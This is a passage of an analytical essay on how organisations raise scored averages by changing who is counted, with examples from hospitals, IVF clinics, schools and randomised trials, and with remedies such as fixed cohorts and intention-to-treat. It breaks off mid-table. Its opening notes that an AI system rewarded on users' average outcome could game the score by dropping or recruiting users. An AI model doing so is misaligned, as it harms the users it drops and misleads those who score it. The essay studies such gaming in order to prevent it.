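# Fixed cohorts, intention-to-treat, risk adjustment and counterfactual baselines as defences against choosing whom to serve

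## How changing who is counted raises an average

Governments, funders and patients often judge an organisation by an average, such as a hospital's death rate or the share of a job-training centre's trainees who find work. That average depends on both how each person fares and who is counted. An organisation with some say over who is counted can therefore improve its average without changing anyone's outcome. The same holds for an AI system rewarded for the average outcome of its users. Medicine, programme evaluation and health insurance faced this problem long before machine learning did, and each field has developed defences against it.

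The *served average* is the mean outcome over whoever the agent serves at the time of scoring. The agent may be a hospital, school, insurer or piece of software, and the outcome may be any measured quantity, such as survival, earnings or reported wellbeing. A *selection incentive* is a reward for changing who is counted in the average instead of improving anyone's outcome.

Suppose an agent serves ten clients, five "easy" ones at 8 on some scale of wellbeing and five "hard" ones at 4. The average among the clients served is 6, and the agent can raise it to 6.5 in quite different ways.

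| What the agent does | Sum of outcomes | Clients | Served average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| Raises every hard client from 4 to 5 | 65 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Drops two hard clients | 52 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Recruits or creates ten people at 7 | 130 | 20 | 6.5 |

Improving the hard clients' outcomes makes five people better off. Dropping two of those clients helps nobody and may harm those two. Whether ten recruits gain anything depends on how they would have fared elsewhere, and it is not obvious what "elsewhere" would mean for people the agent brings into existence. A scorer who sees only the average cannot tell which of these changes raised it.

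Removing a person with outcome $x$ from a group of $n$ people with mean $M$ changes the mean by $(M-x)/(n-1)$, and adding such a person changes it by $(x-M)/(n+1)$. Dropping one hard client from the original ten raises the average by 2/9 (about 0.22). To get the same rise without changing who is counted, the agent would have to add about 2.2 points to somebody's wellbeing. If that is harder than dismissing a client, an agent scored on the average has an incentive to dismiss.

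The served average can also fall when the agent helps someone. Suppose a person outside the service stands at 2 and the agent could raise her to 5. Admitting her makes her three points better off and leaves everyone else unaffected, yet the served average falls from 6 to 65/11, about 5.9. The economists Barnow and Smith (2004) describe the underlying mismatch in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, using $Y_1$ for a person's outcome with the programme and $Y_0$ for the outcome the same person would have had without it. The main American training programme for disadvantaged workers in the 1980s and 1990s, under the Job Training Partnership Act, aimed to raise $Y_1-Y_0$ over the long run. However, it paid its local centres for short-term $Y_1$, and a served average is also a mean of $Y_1$.

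### Splitting a change into improvement and composition

The *composition effect* is the part of a change in an average that comes from a change in membership. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the usual way of calculating it in 1955. Her problem was that two populations can have different death rates because people of the same age die at different rates, or merely because one population is older. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of such methods, credits her with an additive split of the difference, which demography textbooks still teach. In the notation of *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), lightly adapted, the split is

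$$\bar{y}_1-\bar{y}_0=\underbrace{\sum_{c}(w_{c1}-w_{c0})\,\frac{y_{c1}+y_{c0}}{2}}_{\text{composition effect}}+\underbrace{\sum_{c}(y_{c1}-y_{c0})\,\frac{w_{c1}+w_{c0}}{2}}_{\text{change within groups}}$$

where $c$ runs over groups such as "easy" and "hard", $w$ is a group's share of the membership, $y$ is its mean outcome, and 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later dates. When the agent raises every hard client by a point, the shares stay put and the whole 0.5 falls under change within groups. When it drops two hard clients, the easy share goes from 0.5 to 0.625 and the hard share from 0.5 to 0.375. Outcomes within each group do not move, so the composition effect is 0.125 × 8 − 0.125 × 4, which is again the whole 0.5.

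When an agent changes both who is counted and how well they do, the split between composition and improvement depends on the convention used. Suppose the agent drops two hard clients and raises the other three by a point each. The mean rises by 0.875 to 55/8, and the formula above assigns 0.4375 to each part. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes a version that measures the change in composition at the old outcomes and the change in outcomes at the new composition. It gives 0.5 to composition and 0.375 to improvement. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* uses a three-part version for its main results, with a separate interaction term. Here it gives 0.5 to composition, 0.5 to improvement and −0.125 to the interaction. Each version sums to 0.875, but an agent paid on the "improvement" part would earn different amounts under each, so the scorer has to pick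 the convention in advance.

A more serious weakness is that the formula depends on the groups the scorer has recorded. Suppose the five hard clients stood at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, still averaging 4. The agent replaces the two lowest with two other "hard" clients who already stand at 5. The hard group now averages 5, the served average is 6.5, and the group shares have not changed. Kitagawa's formula attributes the entire gain to change within groups, although nobody's life has improved.

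Following individuals instead of groups repairs this. Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be the mean outcome, before and after, of the people who stay. Let the leavers make up a share $\ell$ of the old membership with mean $L$, and the joiners a share $j$ of the new membership with mean $J$. Then

$$\bar{y}_1-\bar{y}_0=(s_1-s_0)+\ell\,(s_0-L)+j\,(J-s_1).$$

The first term is the change among people who were there throughout, and the other two together are the composition effect. Dropping two hard clients gives 0.2 × (6.5 − 4) = 0.5. Adding ten people at 7 gives 0.5 × (7 − 6) = 0.5. Economists call this the Melitz–Polanec decomposition with entry and exit, and *Decomposing Wage Stagnation* (2026) contrasts it with a method that holds the set of categories fixed. Ecologists use a related method. *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) describes how Fox and Kerr compared the total function of an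 ecosystem at two sites by separating species gained, species lost and changes in the species common to both. The Price equation is a general way of accounting for change in a population's average trait. It is relevant here because natural selection works through composition, so a herd's average milk yield can rise over generations even if no cow gives more than she did before.

Even with complete individual records, the split shows only who was in the average at each date, not how much the agent helped them. People who stay may have improved for reasons unrelated to the agent. The woman whom the agent admits and raises from 2 to 5 is a real success, but the formula counts her as a joiner who lowers the mean.

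### Four ways to change membership

An agent can control who enters by turning applicants away or seeking out people who will score well. Evaluators of job training call this cream-skimming.

An organisation can raise its average by pushing out people who lower it. It can expel them openly, or make them leave through neglect, delay or unpleasant treatment. A learning system can also drive dissatisfied users away without anyone having designed it to.

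An organisation can raise its average by relabelling people, without changing whom it serves or how. Barnow and Smith report that some centres under the Job Training Partnership Act helped people search for jobs without enrolling them. If a person found work, the centre enrolled her, recorded a placement and promptly closed her file. If she did not, the centre never counted her as a participant. The programme also counted only people whose participation had formally ended, which gave centres a reason to keep people who had not found work on the rolls. Under an earlier programme, auditors had found participants still listed two or three years after their last contact. Relabelling can also raise two averages at once. If one ward's patients score 9, 8 and 7 and another's score 5, 4 and 3, reassigning the patient who scored 7 to the second ward raises the first ward's mean from 8 to 8.5 and the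 second's from 4 to 4.75.

Finally, an agent can affect who lives and who comes to exist. If one hard client in the running example dies and the scorer averages over survivors, the mean rises to 56/9, about 6.2, as it would if the agent had dismissed him. A policy that leads to the birth of people who will score above the current mean also raises the average, without affecting anyone already alive.

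Membership also changes without any action by the agent, because people decide for themselves whether to join and when to leave. The effect on the average is the same in either case, which makes it hard to assign responsibility. Fewer than 5 per cent of those eligible for the Job Training Partnership Act programme took part in a given year, and participants differed from the eligible population. Those eligible included many working people in stable jobs and others outside the labour force, and neither group had much reason to apply. Heckman and Smith, whose study Barnow and Smith summarise, divided the path into the programme into stages: being eligible, knowing about the programme, applying and being accepted, and taking part. Among people with fewer than ten years of schooling, lack of awareness accounted for much of the low participation, and staff had little or no control over that. Comparing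 participants with everyone eligible would therefore overstate how much the staff selected.

An agent can shape choices that still look like the clients' own through where it advertises, how long its forms are, or how pleasant it makes its service for different people. The useful test is whether the agent would act differently if membership no longer affected its score.

### Deaths per bed and deaths per patient

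Victorian doctors argued over several of these points in the 1860s. In *Notes on Hospitals* (third edition, 1863), Florence Nightingale wanted to show that badly built and overcrowded hospitals killed patients. She printed a table drawn from the reports of the Registrar-General, for whom her ally William Farr, a physician and statistician, analysed deaths. The 24 London hospitals in the table held 4,214 inmates on 8 April 1861 and recorded 3,828 deaths over the whole of that year. Dividing the deaths by the inmates, the table gave a mortality of 90.84 per cent, compared with 83.16 per cent for hospitals in large provincial towns and 39.41 per cent for county hospitals.

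Farr had calculated deaths per occupied bed, as Iezzoni (1996) explains in *100 Apples Divided by 15 Red Herrings*, the fullest modern account of the quarrel. He divided a year's deaths by the number of beds occupied on a single day. When statisticians divided by all the patients treated during the year, the death rate at 14 London hospitals averaged 9.7 per cent. Most of the gap comes from turnover. With stays of about a month, one bed holds around a dozen patients in a year, any of whom may die.

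London doctors were furious at Farr's method. John Bristowe, a physician, calculated that it would give hospitals recovery rates of around 900 per cent, and the surgeon Timothy Holmes found a hospital with a mortality of 130 per cent. Farr replied that the usual rate was also flawed because it ignored time. Patients seldom entered hospital at the start of an illness and often left before its end, so a hospital that kept them for 39 days on average would see more of the deaths than one that kept them for 27. He had a point, and the two rates reward different conduct. A hospital can lower its deaths per patient by admitting many trivial cases for short stays, and its deaths per bed by letting safe convalescents linger. The Statistical Society, with Farr as its treasurer, soon published rates for 1863 based on patients treated.

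Neither denominator accounted for which patients a hospital took. Many provincial hospitals refused people with tuberculosis or fevers and people who were already dying, and the city hospitals took them. Bristowe asked whether Farr had overlooked the severity of the cases altogether. Nightingale conceded that hospitals differed in the diseases, ages and condition of the people they received, but still called the table's results "quite reliable". She also described how some hospitals discharged incurable patients who died in another hospital a day or two later, which lowered the first hospital's death rate and raised the second's. A government report of 1863, which Iezzoni quotes, found that hospitals also counted deaths differently. Most included people who arrived dead, many did not, and some left out anybody who died within 24 hours of admission.

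These hospitals had a motive to report low death rates, since they depended on charity and their subscribers read the statistics. A rule against admitting fever patients may still have had an honest purpose, such as keeping infection off the wards, but it lowered the reported death rate either way.

London hospitals began publishing annual figures for comparison in 1862, according to *Revisiting Nightingale´s vision to assess the outcomes of hospital treatment* (Street, 2021). The series ended in 1866, after a committee of the Royal College of Surgeons objected to the cost and doubted that hospitals could record cases uniformly enough to compare. Later research supports this doubt. Shahian, Wolf and Iezzoni (2010) compared four common methods of calculating hospital-wide mortality. Of 28 hospitals that one method classed as worse than expected in 2006, another classed 12 as better than expected.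 One explanation they offer is that the methods had inconsistent rules about which patients to include. Others are differences in statistical technique and the possibility that hospital-wide mortality is a poor measure of quality.

### Four remedies and three questions

There are four main remedies. A fixed cohort is a group to be scored whose membership is set before the agent can influence it. Intention-to-treat accounting counts every person under the arm or agent the organisers assigned them to, whatever they then received. Risk adjustment compares each person's outcome or cost with what a model predicts for someone with the same recorded features. A counterfactual baseline is an estimate of what outcomes would have been without the agent, or under a default policy, and the agent's score is the difference between the actual outcomes and that estimate.

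Three questions apply to each remedy: which way of changing membership it prevents, what the scorer must know to use it, and what new way to game the score it creates. A small example from job training shows why the third question is necessary. The Department of Labor limited inactivity to 90 days to stop centres from keeping failures on the rolls indefinitely. Courty and Marschke, whose work Barnow and Smith review, found that centres' file closures then bunched on the day services ended for trainees who had a job that day, and at the end of the 90 days for those who did not.

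## Scoring a cohort fixed in advance

To fix a cohort before the agent can influence its membership, the scorer has to make four decisions. The entry rule sets who counts, such as everyone enrolled at a clinic or every child in a school district. The entry date sets when the list closes, and the follow-up period sets how long the scorer waits before measuring outcomes. The scorer must also decide how to count people who leave. Under the strictest rule, they count until the end of follow-up, wherever they have gone.

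The served average involves none of these decisions. It describes an open population, which people can join and leave until scoring.

Suppose the scorer lists the ten clients from the earlier example on 1 January and measures all ten on 31 December. During the year the agent drops two hard clients, who fall from 4 to 3 without its help. The five easy clients are still at 8 and the other three hard clients at 4, so the ten outcomes sum to 58 and the score is 5.8. In the earlier example, dropping the same two clients raised the average among clients still served from 6 to 6.5. If the agent instead keeps all ten clients and recruits ten more people at 7, the score stays at 6 because the recruits are not on the list. If it keeps all ten and raises every hard client by a point, the score rises to 6.5.

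The same people are on the list at both dates, so the terms for leavers and joiners in the earlier decomposition are zero, and so is the composition effect. The score rises only if the people on the list do better, though the agent may not be the cause.

Anyone can calculate a served average from the agent's own records, but to score a fixed cohort, the scorer has to trace the two people who left and measure them as carefully as the eight who stayed. The strict rule also holds the agent responsible for people who refuse its service, which may seem unfair.

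The agent's incentive to admit new people depends on how wide the entry rule is. If the list holds only existing clients, the agent gets no credit for admitting the woman who stands at 2 and raising her to 5. If the list holds everyone in the area who needs the service, she is on it from the start, and helping her raises the mean of the eleven people from 62/11 (about 5.6) to 65/11 (about 5.9).

### Births per transfer, per cycle and per patient

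A woman having in vitro fertilisation (IVF) takes drugs to stimulate her ovaries, a doctor retrieves her eggs, a laboratory fertilises them, and the doctor transfers an embryo to her womb. MDedge's *Understanding clinic-reported IVF success rates* explains that some women who start never reach retrieval and others never reach a transfer. A clinic can therefore divide its births by the transfers it performed or by the treatment cycles it started.

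Suppose 100 women start treatment, 60 reach an embryo transfer and 24 give birth. The success rate is 40 per cent per transfer and 24 per cent per cycle started. If the clinic cancels the transfer for the 20 women with the weakest embryos, two of whom would have had a child, it has 22 births from 40 transfers. Success per transfer rises to 55 per cent, but success per cycle started falls to 22 per cent.

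A 1992 law requires American fertility clinics to report their results, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes. Kushnir, Barad and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Embryo Banking on U.S. National Assisted Reproductive Technology Live Birth Rates*, argue that Congress meant the denominator to be every attempt at ovarian stimulation. However, the CDC left out cycles in which the clinic froze all the embryos for later use (embryo banking). It had a sensible reason, since a cycle without a transfer cannot produce a pregnancy. But this let a clinic remove a patient from the denominator by freezing all her embryos, and if none were ever good enough to transfer, she stayed out of it.

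Banking was common enough to matter. Clinics performed 190,773 cycles in 2013, and the CDC based its main figures on the 163,209 that began with the intention of transferring an embryo. Those cycles led to 54,323 live-birth deliveries, a rate of 33 per cent. Dividing by all the cycles gives 28 per cent. Kushnir and colleagues recalculated the 2013 rates for women using their own eggs:

| Woman's age | Births per fresh cycle, banking left out | Births per transfer of thawed embryos | All births per stimulation cycle started |
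|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 39.9% | 44.1% | 52.7% |
| 38–40 | 21.1% | 35.7% | 26.8% |
| Over 44 | 1.6% | 14.2% | 4.0% |

For women over 44, the rate per thawed transfer is more than three times the rate per cycle started. These women also banked most often, in 56.5 per cent of their cycles, compared with 15.5 per cent for women under 35.

The team's main claim is that leaving out banking cycles inflated the fresh-cycle rate for the oldest group by 56.3 per cent, because the rate falls from 1.6 to 0.7 per cent when the denominator includes them. This overstates the problem because it counts a banking cycle as a failure even if a thawed embryo later became a child. The last column of the table is fairer because it counts all the births.

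Kushnir and colleagues also compared the 110 clinics that banked more than the national average with the other 357. The high-banking clinics reported a higher success rate per thawed cycle (41.8 per cent against 33.4 per cent) but a lower one per stimulation cycle started (32.8 per cent against 38.8 per cent). The comparison does not adjust for age, so some of the six-point gap may exist because the high-banking clinics treated older women. It still shows that the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. The same team had earlier found that clinics with inflated rates were gaining market share.

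The recalculated rate is not quite a cohort rate either, because it divides the births of 2013 by the cycles of 2013, and some of those births came from embryos frozen in earlier years. The CDC's current method follows each egg retrieval forward, and its cumulative rates include transfers within a year of the retrieval, according to CDC's *ART Success Rates* (ART is assisted reproductive technology, which is mostly IVF). Cycles count even if the clinic discontinued them partway, according to CDC's *Commonly Asked Questions*. The measure therefore has all four parts of a fixed cohort, with an intended retrieval as the entry rule. However, when the CDC restructured its reports in 2016, it still left out cycles started to bank eggs and cycles with experimental procedures, as *Utilization of preimplantation genetic testing in the USA* notes.

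Clinics can also count patients instead of cycles. The *National Summary Report 2023* (2025) from the Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology, to which most American clinics belong, gives both kinds of figure for women under 35 using their own eggs. The first embryo transfer led to a live birth for 39.4 per cent of intended retrievals. Including later transfers from the same retrieval raises this to about 53 per cent, and 68.2 per cent of new patients eventually had a live birth. A woman who succeeds on her second retrieval counts as one failure and one success when retrievals are counted, but as a single success when patients are. Counting patients properly requires following the women who give up or change clinics.

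Clinics that choose their own denominators choose different ones. *Direct-to-consumer advertising of success rates for medically assisted reproduction*, a review of British clinic websites, found nine measures of live births. Twenty-two clinics gave births per cycle started, 11 gave births per transfer, and three did not define the denominator. One clinic gave a cumulative rate per patient but did not make clear when it stopped following patients. Britain's fertility regulator has recommended births per embryo transfer, according to *Analysis of online information about success rates in fertility clinics in Spain*. That figure is useful to a woman with an embryo ready to transfer but a poor guide for somebody choosing where to start treatment.

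### Schools that choose who sits the test

A school judged on its test results has a similar choice of denominator. If only pupils who sit the test count, the group's membership can change until the morning of the exam.

The economist David Figlio looked for evidence of this in Florida's suspension records. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) describes his sample of 41,803 incidents at 504 schools over four years. Each incident led to the suspension of two pupils, and in 60 per cent of cases one received a longer punishment than the other. Comparing two pupils from the same incident helps separate the effect of their test scores from the seriousness of what happened. Schools punished low performers more harshly all year, but the gap grew substantially during the testing period.

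A spokeswoman for the state's education department replied that excluding low performers no longer helped schools, because the state had rewarded improvement since 2002. This reply is only partly convincing. If improvement means this year's average minus last year's, keeping low scorers away still raises it. If the state instead tracks each pupil's progress, schools have a reason to keep away the pupils they expect to progress least.

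Schools can also exempt pupils officially. Two working papers from 2002, one by Figlio and Getzler and one by Cullen and Reback, found that schools under pressure classified more pupils as having special needs or limited English, which took them out of the tested group. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) reviews both papers and adds a detailed case from Chicago. From 1996 the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils met national norms in reading, and staff at schools that failed to improve could lose their jobs. Scores for many pupils in special education did not count.

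Jacob used individual pupils' records from before and after the change, and controlled for their earlier scores, their background and existing trends. By 1998 the policy had raised the share of pupils in special education by between 1 and 3 percentage points, a relative rise of 14 to 24 per cent. The increase was largest in the schools with the strongest incentive. Among sixth-graders whose earlier scores put them at risk of placement, the rate rose by 50 per cent in the lowest-achieving schools, about 32 per cent in the middle group, and not at all in the highest.

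These exclusions did not produce most of Chicago's improvement. Maths and reading scores rose by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and Jacob's estimates barely changed when he included the unreported pupils. Scores on a separate, lower-stakes state exam did not rise comparably, which suggests that pupils had mainly learned the skills in the scored test and tried harder on the day. A school can manipulate which pupils' scores count and change its teaching at the same time, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

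Counting more pupils' scores can lead schools to test fewer pupils if schools also decide whom to test. Before 1997, Chicago counted the scores of all tested pupils in its bilingual programmes, and officials said many teachers avoided testing these pupils for fear of low results. The district then stopped counting the scores of pupils with three years or fewer in a bilingual programme, so that teachers would test them for diagnostic purposes.

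In England, the worry is that pupils leave the school altogether. League tables count only pupils still on a school's roll shortly before the end of secondary education, according to UK Data Service's *Who's left?*. "Off-rolling" is the illegal practice of unofficially removing pupils to improve exam results or relieve a budget. The Education Policy Institute (2019), a research body, tried to estimate its possible extent by counting exits that were neither formal expulsions nor apparent family decisions, such as moving house. Schools Week reported that these exits affected 8.1 per cent of pupils due to finish in 2017, up from 7.8 per cent of the 2011 group. The Independent reported that 6 per cent of secondary schools accounted for 23 per cent of the exits, and that one in three pupils in the care system were affected.

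The 8.1 per cent figure is closer to a ceiling than an estimate. According to Tes, an education magazine, the institute said of a later count that the data could not show whether leaving was in the pupils' interests, so nobody could conclusively call the exits off-rolling. A narrower count by FFT Education Datalab, another research group, found about 22,000 children who had left mainstream state schools and did not reappear in state education. Of these, 15,400 had no recorded qualifications from a recognised school or college. After allowing for emigration and deaths, Datalab was left with between 6,200 and 7,700 children, Schools Week reported, a little over 1 per cent of a year group.

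Tes reported some direct evidence of motive, a document in which a trust that ran several schools had considered whether taking low-achieving pupils off the roll would raise its league-table scores. FFT Education Datalab calculated that if schools had to count their leavers, results would fall overall at sponsored academies, a type of state school run by an outside trust, and would change more in London than in other regions.

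### The four-year graduation rate

American high schools have had to count many of their leavers since the school year 2010–11. Under federal regulations of 2008, each state must calculate an adjusted cohort graduation rate:

$$\frac{\text{cohort members with a regular diploma within four years}}{\text{first-time ninth-graders}+\text{transfers in}-\text{transfers out}-\text{emigrants}-\text{deaths}}$$

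A pupil who drops out, repeats a year or leaves to study for an equivalency certificate stays in the graduation rate's denominator, so pushing him out does not raise the rate. To remove someone as a transfer, a school needs official written evidence that he has enrolled in a programme leading to a regular diploma. For an emigrant, a written note of what a parent said is enough. Pupils usually enter ninth grade at 14 or 15, so few die before graduating, and removing those who do makes little difference to a high school's score. The same rule would ruin a hospital's score by leaving out the patients who died.

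Graduation also suits a fixed cohort because the scorer can count anyone without a recorded diploma as a non-graduate, without having to trace everyone. Test scores and measures of wellbeing have no such default, so the scorer must either find the people who left or assign them a value.

The weak point is the code that a school enters when a pupil leaves, because coding a pupil as a transfer removes them from the cohort. In a cohort of $n$ pupils with a graduation rate of $p$, helping one more pupil to graduate raises the rate by $1/n$. Falsely coding a non-graduate as a transfer raises it by $p/(n-1)$, which in a large cohort is almost exactly $p$ times as much, so the temptation grows as the rate improves. At a rate of 80 per cent, a false transfer raises the rate by about four-fifths as much as a real graduation and only requires entering a different code.

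The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General, in *Calculating and Reporting Graduation Rates in California* (2018), examined the pupils due to graduate in 2014. The state had removed 42,352 of them from the cohort, 10,543 without a valid reason. Of those 10,543, 9,886 had moved to adult education and 657 to community college, neither of which led to a regular high school diploma. The state had also counted as graduates 1,849 people who held only alternative qualifications. Gewertz (2018) reported that correcting both errors would have lowered the graduation rate from 81 to 79 per cent.

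The auditors' numbers allow a rough split of the error between wrongful removals and false graduates. California reported 399,041 graduates and a rate of 81.0 per cent, so its cohort must have had about 492,600 members. Putting back the 10,543 wrongly removed pupils lowers the rate to about 79.3 per cent, and subtracting the 1,849 false graduates lowers it to about 78.9. Wrongful removals therefore account for about four-fifths of the error.

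The auditors also checked paperwork at Los Angeles Unified, the Los Angeles County education office and a large charter school. Of 110 removals they sampled, 64 lacked the required documents. California fairly objected that a missing document does not mean the pupil's reason for leaving was false. The state also argued that its law treats adult education diplomas as equivalent, and that it had applied its method consistently. An official said the federal guidance was vague, but the auditors disagreed and noted that the state had never asked for clarification. None of this proves that anyone meant to inflate the rate, but the state did not check how its districts documented removals, so it could not have told an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

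An audit reproduced in ProcurementExpress' *Finding 1213765 (2025-002)* (2026) found that a district under California's education department could not document 14 of 60 removals, a problem auditors had raised there before. According to LA School Report's *California inflated its high school graduation rate by 2%, federal audit finds*, federal investigators found that Alabama had inflated the numerator by counting pupils with alternative diplomas or too few credits as graduates, which contributed to a 17-point rise in its rate between 2011 and 2015.

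Checking exit codes against records that schools do not control is a better defence than more paperwork. The Oregon Department of Education's *Cohort Graduation Rate Audits* describes how the department compared the pupils whom schools had reported as dead with a file of school-age deaths from the state's public health agency. For transfers, a state could look for the pupil's name on the new school's roll, but this would not work for home schooling or a move abroad.

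### Before the entry date, after the deadline and off the list

Even with perfect exit codes, an agent can select people before the list closes. If our agent knows that the scorer will list its clients on 1 January, it can drop the hard ones in December. Fertility clinics can discourage a woman with poor prospects before she starts a cycle, and a surgeon judged on deaths can decline a risky operation. The CDC warns in its *2021 National ART Summary* that comparisons between clinics may not be meaningful, because their patients differ.

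In Chicago's schools, pupils had to pass the test to leave third, sixth and eighth grade, so a teacher could postpone this requirement for a weak pupil by holding the pupil back in an earlier grade. Jacob found that in 1997 the share of pupils repeating second grade doubled from about 2.5 per cent. In fourth, fifth and seventh grades, where a little over 1 per cent had repeated the year, the share rose by 150 to 200 per cent. Teachers may have thought that these pupils needed more time, and holding them back gave them an extra year of teaching, but it also kept them out of the next tested grade that year.

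A scorer can make this harder by keeping the entry date secret, but that does not stop an agent that avoids hard cases all year. It is safer to base entry on something the agent does not control, such as living in a district or being born in a given year. The list then includes people who never became clients, and the agent is scored on them too.

The end of follow-up gives a school a reason to concentrate on pupils who can graduate in time, because a pupil who would need a fifth year adds nothing to a four-year rate. The school can also falsify the graduation date. The Office of Inspector General examined 24 Los Angeles pupils who were taking classes at another school after the deadline of 15 August 2014. The district had recorded 12 of them as graduating that May or June. The auditors chose these pupils because they looked suspicious, so the proportion can't be used to estimate how common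 backdating was.

Harms can also arrive late. An agent can raise its score by making a client one point better off in December, even if he is two points worse off in March as a result. Similarly, Deming (2016), writing about school accountability in Texas, argues that incentives based on short-term test results may draw schools away from work that helps pupils in the long term but doesn't raise their scores. Extending the follow-up period helps, and Oregon tracks cohorts for five years as well as four. But a longer wait makes the score less useful for deciding what to change now, and the scorer will lose track of more people.

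A score based on a fixed cohort ignores everyone outside it. If an agent could spend the same effort raising an outsider from 2 to 5 or a client in the cohort from 8 to 8.1, it would be rewarded only for the second. It would also face no penalty for taking resources away from outsiders. Outsiders may even go untracked. In California, the state's data system stopped tracking pupils once a school had coded them as moving to adult education or community college, so the 10,543 wrongly removed pupils disappeared from the records as well as from the score.

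### When the list goes stale

The main objection to a closed list is that needs change. After five years, some of the original clients may no longer need the service, while people who have since fallen ill or moved into the area may need it badly. An agent scored on the old list has a reason to keep giving small benefits to the first group and ignore the second. A list of names also cannot include people not yet born.

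The usual reply is to use rolling cohorts, in which the scorer opens a new list at regular intervals and follows each for the same length of time. Both American systems work this way. A new class enters ninth grade every autumn, and the CDC groups treatment cycles by year. Newcomers begin to count within a year, and people who leave still count in the cohort they entered.

Rolling cohorts bring back some of the selection incentive, because the way the agent treats one cohort can determine who enters the next. Suppose the agent drops one hard client of ten soon after this year's list closes, and that client's score falls from 4 to 3. The agent's score for this year drops from 6 to 5.9. If next year's list includes only people who are clients when it is drawn up, the dropped client is left off, and the remaining nine start with an average of 56/9, or about 6.2. The agent loses 0.1 once but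 starts each later year 0.2 higher for as long as that client stays away. If the list instead includes everyone in the area who needs the service, the dropped client is on it at 3 and the agent gains nothing.

Comparing one cohort with another also brings back the composition effect. California reported a graduation rate of 76 per cent for 2010–11 and 83.2 per cent for 2015–16, but the two rates cover different students, so part of the rise could come from a change in who entered ninth grade. The state could use Kitagawa's method to estimate that part, though only for the characteristics it had recorded.

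An entry rule outside the agent's control would deal with much of this, but it works only if somebody else can list the population. A school district has a boundary and a register of children, but a fertility clinic takes patients from anywhere, and nobody lists the women who might have asked it for treatment.

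## Intention-to-treat accounting

A closed list fixes which people are counted but doesn't determine which agent is credited with each person's outcome. Suppose a scorer assigns ten clients to agent A and ten to agent B, and each group has five easy clients who score 8 and five hard ones who score 4. A then persuades two of its hard clients to move to B, where they still score 4. All twenty people remain on the list, and their overall mean is still 6. But if the scorer credits each agent with the clients it has at the end of the year, A's average rises to 6.5 and B's falls to about 5.7.

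Under intention-to-treat accounting, the two clients stay in A's average because the scorer assigned them to A, and both agents score 6. A can still get credit for B's work. If B raises the two clients from 4 to 6, A's score rises to 6.4, although A only sent them away. This gives A a reason to refer clients to a better agent, which a scorer may not mind.

The rule comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients by chance to groups called arms, each with its own treatment. Chance makes the arms alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured, but removing patients afterwards can undo this. *Addressing Dichotomous Data for Participants Excluded from Trial Analysis*, a guide for people who review trials, distinguishes two other ways of counting. Per-protocol analysis leaves out patients who did not follow their assigned treatment, while as-treated analysis counts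 them in the arm whose treatment they received.

Analysing patients by the treatment they were allocated, rather than the one they received, can change a trial's conclusion. *Trial analysis by treatment allocated or by treatment received?* (Chalmers, Matthews and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the statistician David Newell's 1992 comparison of deaths within two years in a trial of coronary bypass surgery. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two treatments were equally good.

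| Analysis | Deaths, medicine | Deaths, surgery | Gap in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat | 29 of 373 (7.8%) | 21 of 395 (5.3%) | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| Per-protocol | 27 of 323 (8.4%) | 15 of 369 (4.1%) | 4.3 | 0.018 |
| As-treated | 33 of 349 (9.5%) | 17 of 419 (4.1%) | 5.4 | 0.003 |

Subtracting one row from another shows where the extra benefit came from. In the surgery arm, 26 patients never had the operation, and six of them died (23 per cent). Per-protocol analysis excludes those six deaths from the surgery group, and as-treated analysis moves them to the medicine group. Some of the 26 may have died before a surgeon could operate or been too ill for surgery. In the medicine arm, 50 patients had surgery, and only two of them died.

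### The effect on people who comply

An intention-to-treat comparison measures the effect of assigning people to a treatment. To estimate the effect of the treatment itself, researchers can use assignment without dropping anyone. Let $Z$ be 1 for people assigned to the treatment and 0 for the others, let $D$ be 1 for people who received it, and let $Y$ be the outcome. Compliers are people who would take the treatment if assigned to it and would not take it otherwise. Then

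$$\text{effect on compliers}=\frac{E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]}{E[D\mid Z=1]-E[D\mid Z=0]}$$

The numerator is the intention-to-treat effect and the denominator is the share of compliers. Everyone else would receive the same treatment in either arm, so they add nothing to the difference between the arms. Dividing that difference by the share of compliers therefore gives the average effect of treatment on compliers.

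This works only if assignment is random and changes what some people receive. Assignment must also affect outcomes only through the treatment received, and nobody can be the kind of person who would take the treatment if assigned to control but refuse it if assigned to treatment. One person's assignment must not affect another person's outcome.

Suppose researchers offer job training to 100 people and withhold it from another 100. In each arm, 60 people would attend if offered a place and 40 would not. Training raises the attenders' chance of finding a job from 40 to 60 per cent, and the others have a 20 per cent chance either way. The expected employment rate is 44 per cent in the first arm and 32 per cent in the second. The intention-to-treat effect is therefore 12 points, and dividing it by 0.6, the share who attend, gives the true effect on attenders, 20 points. If the researchers instead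 drop the 40 people who refused training and compare the rest with everyone in the second arm, they get 28 points. They cannot drop the corresponding 40 people from the second arm, because they did not offer that arm training and so do not know who would have refused.

In the bypass trial, 93.4 per cent of the surgery arm and 13.4 per cent of the medicine arm had surgery. Dividing the 2.5-point gap by the difference, 0.80, gives an effect on compliers of about 3.1 points, well below the 4.3 and 5.4 points in the table's other rows. The uncertainty grows in the same proportion, so this estimate is no firmer than the original gap. It may also be wrong if waiting for an operation was dangerous, because assignment to surgery would then have affected survival even among patients who never had the operation.

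### Patients who take their pills

The Coronary Drug Project tested five drugs on American men who had survived a heart attack. One was clofibrate, which lowers fats in the blood. Murray and Hernán (2016), in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, give five-year death rates of 20.0 per cent for the men assigned to clofibrate and 20.9 per cent for those assigned to placebo, so the drug had no clear effect. Defenders of the drug could object that many men had not taken it properly. Curt Furberg's commentary in the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data* gives the death rates by how many pills the men took:

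| Arm | Took at least 80% of pills | Took fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
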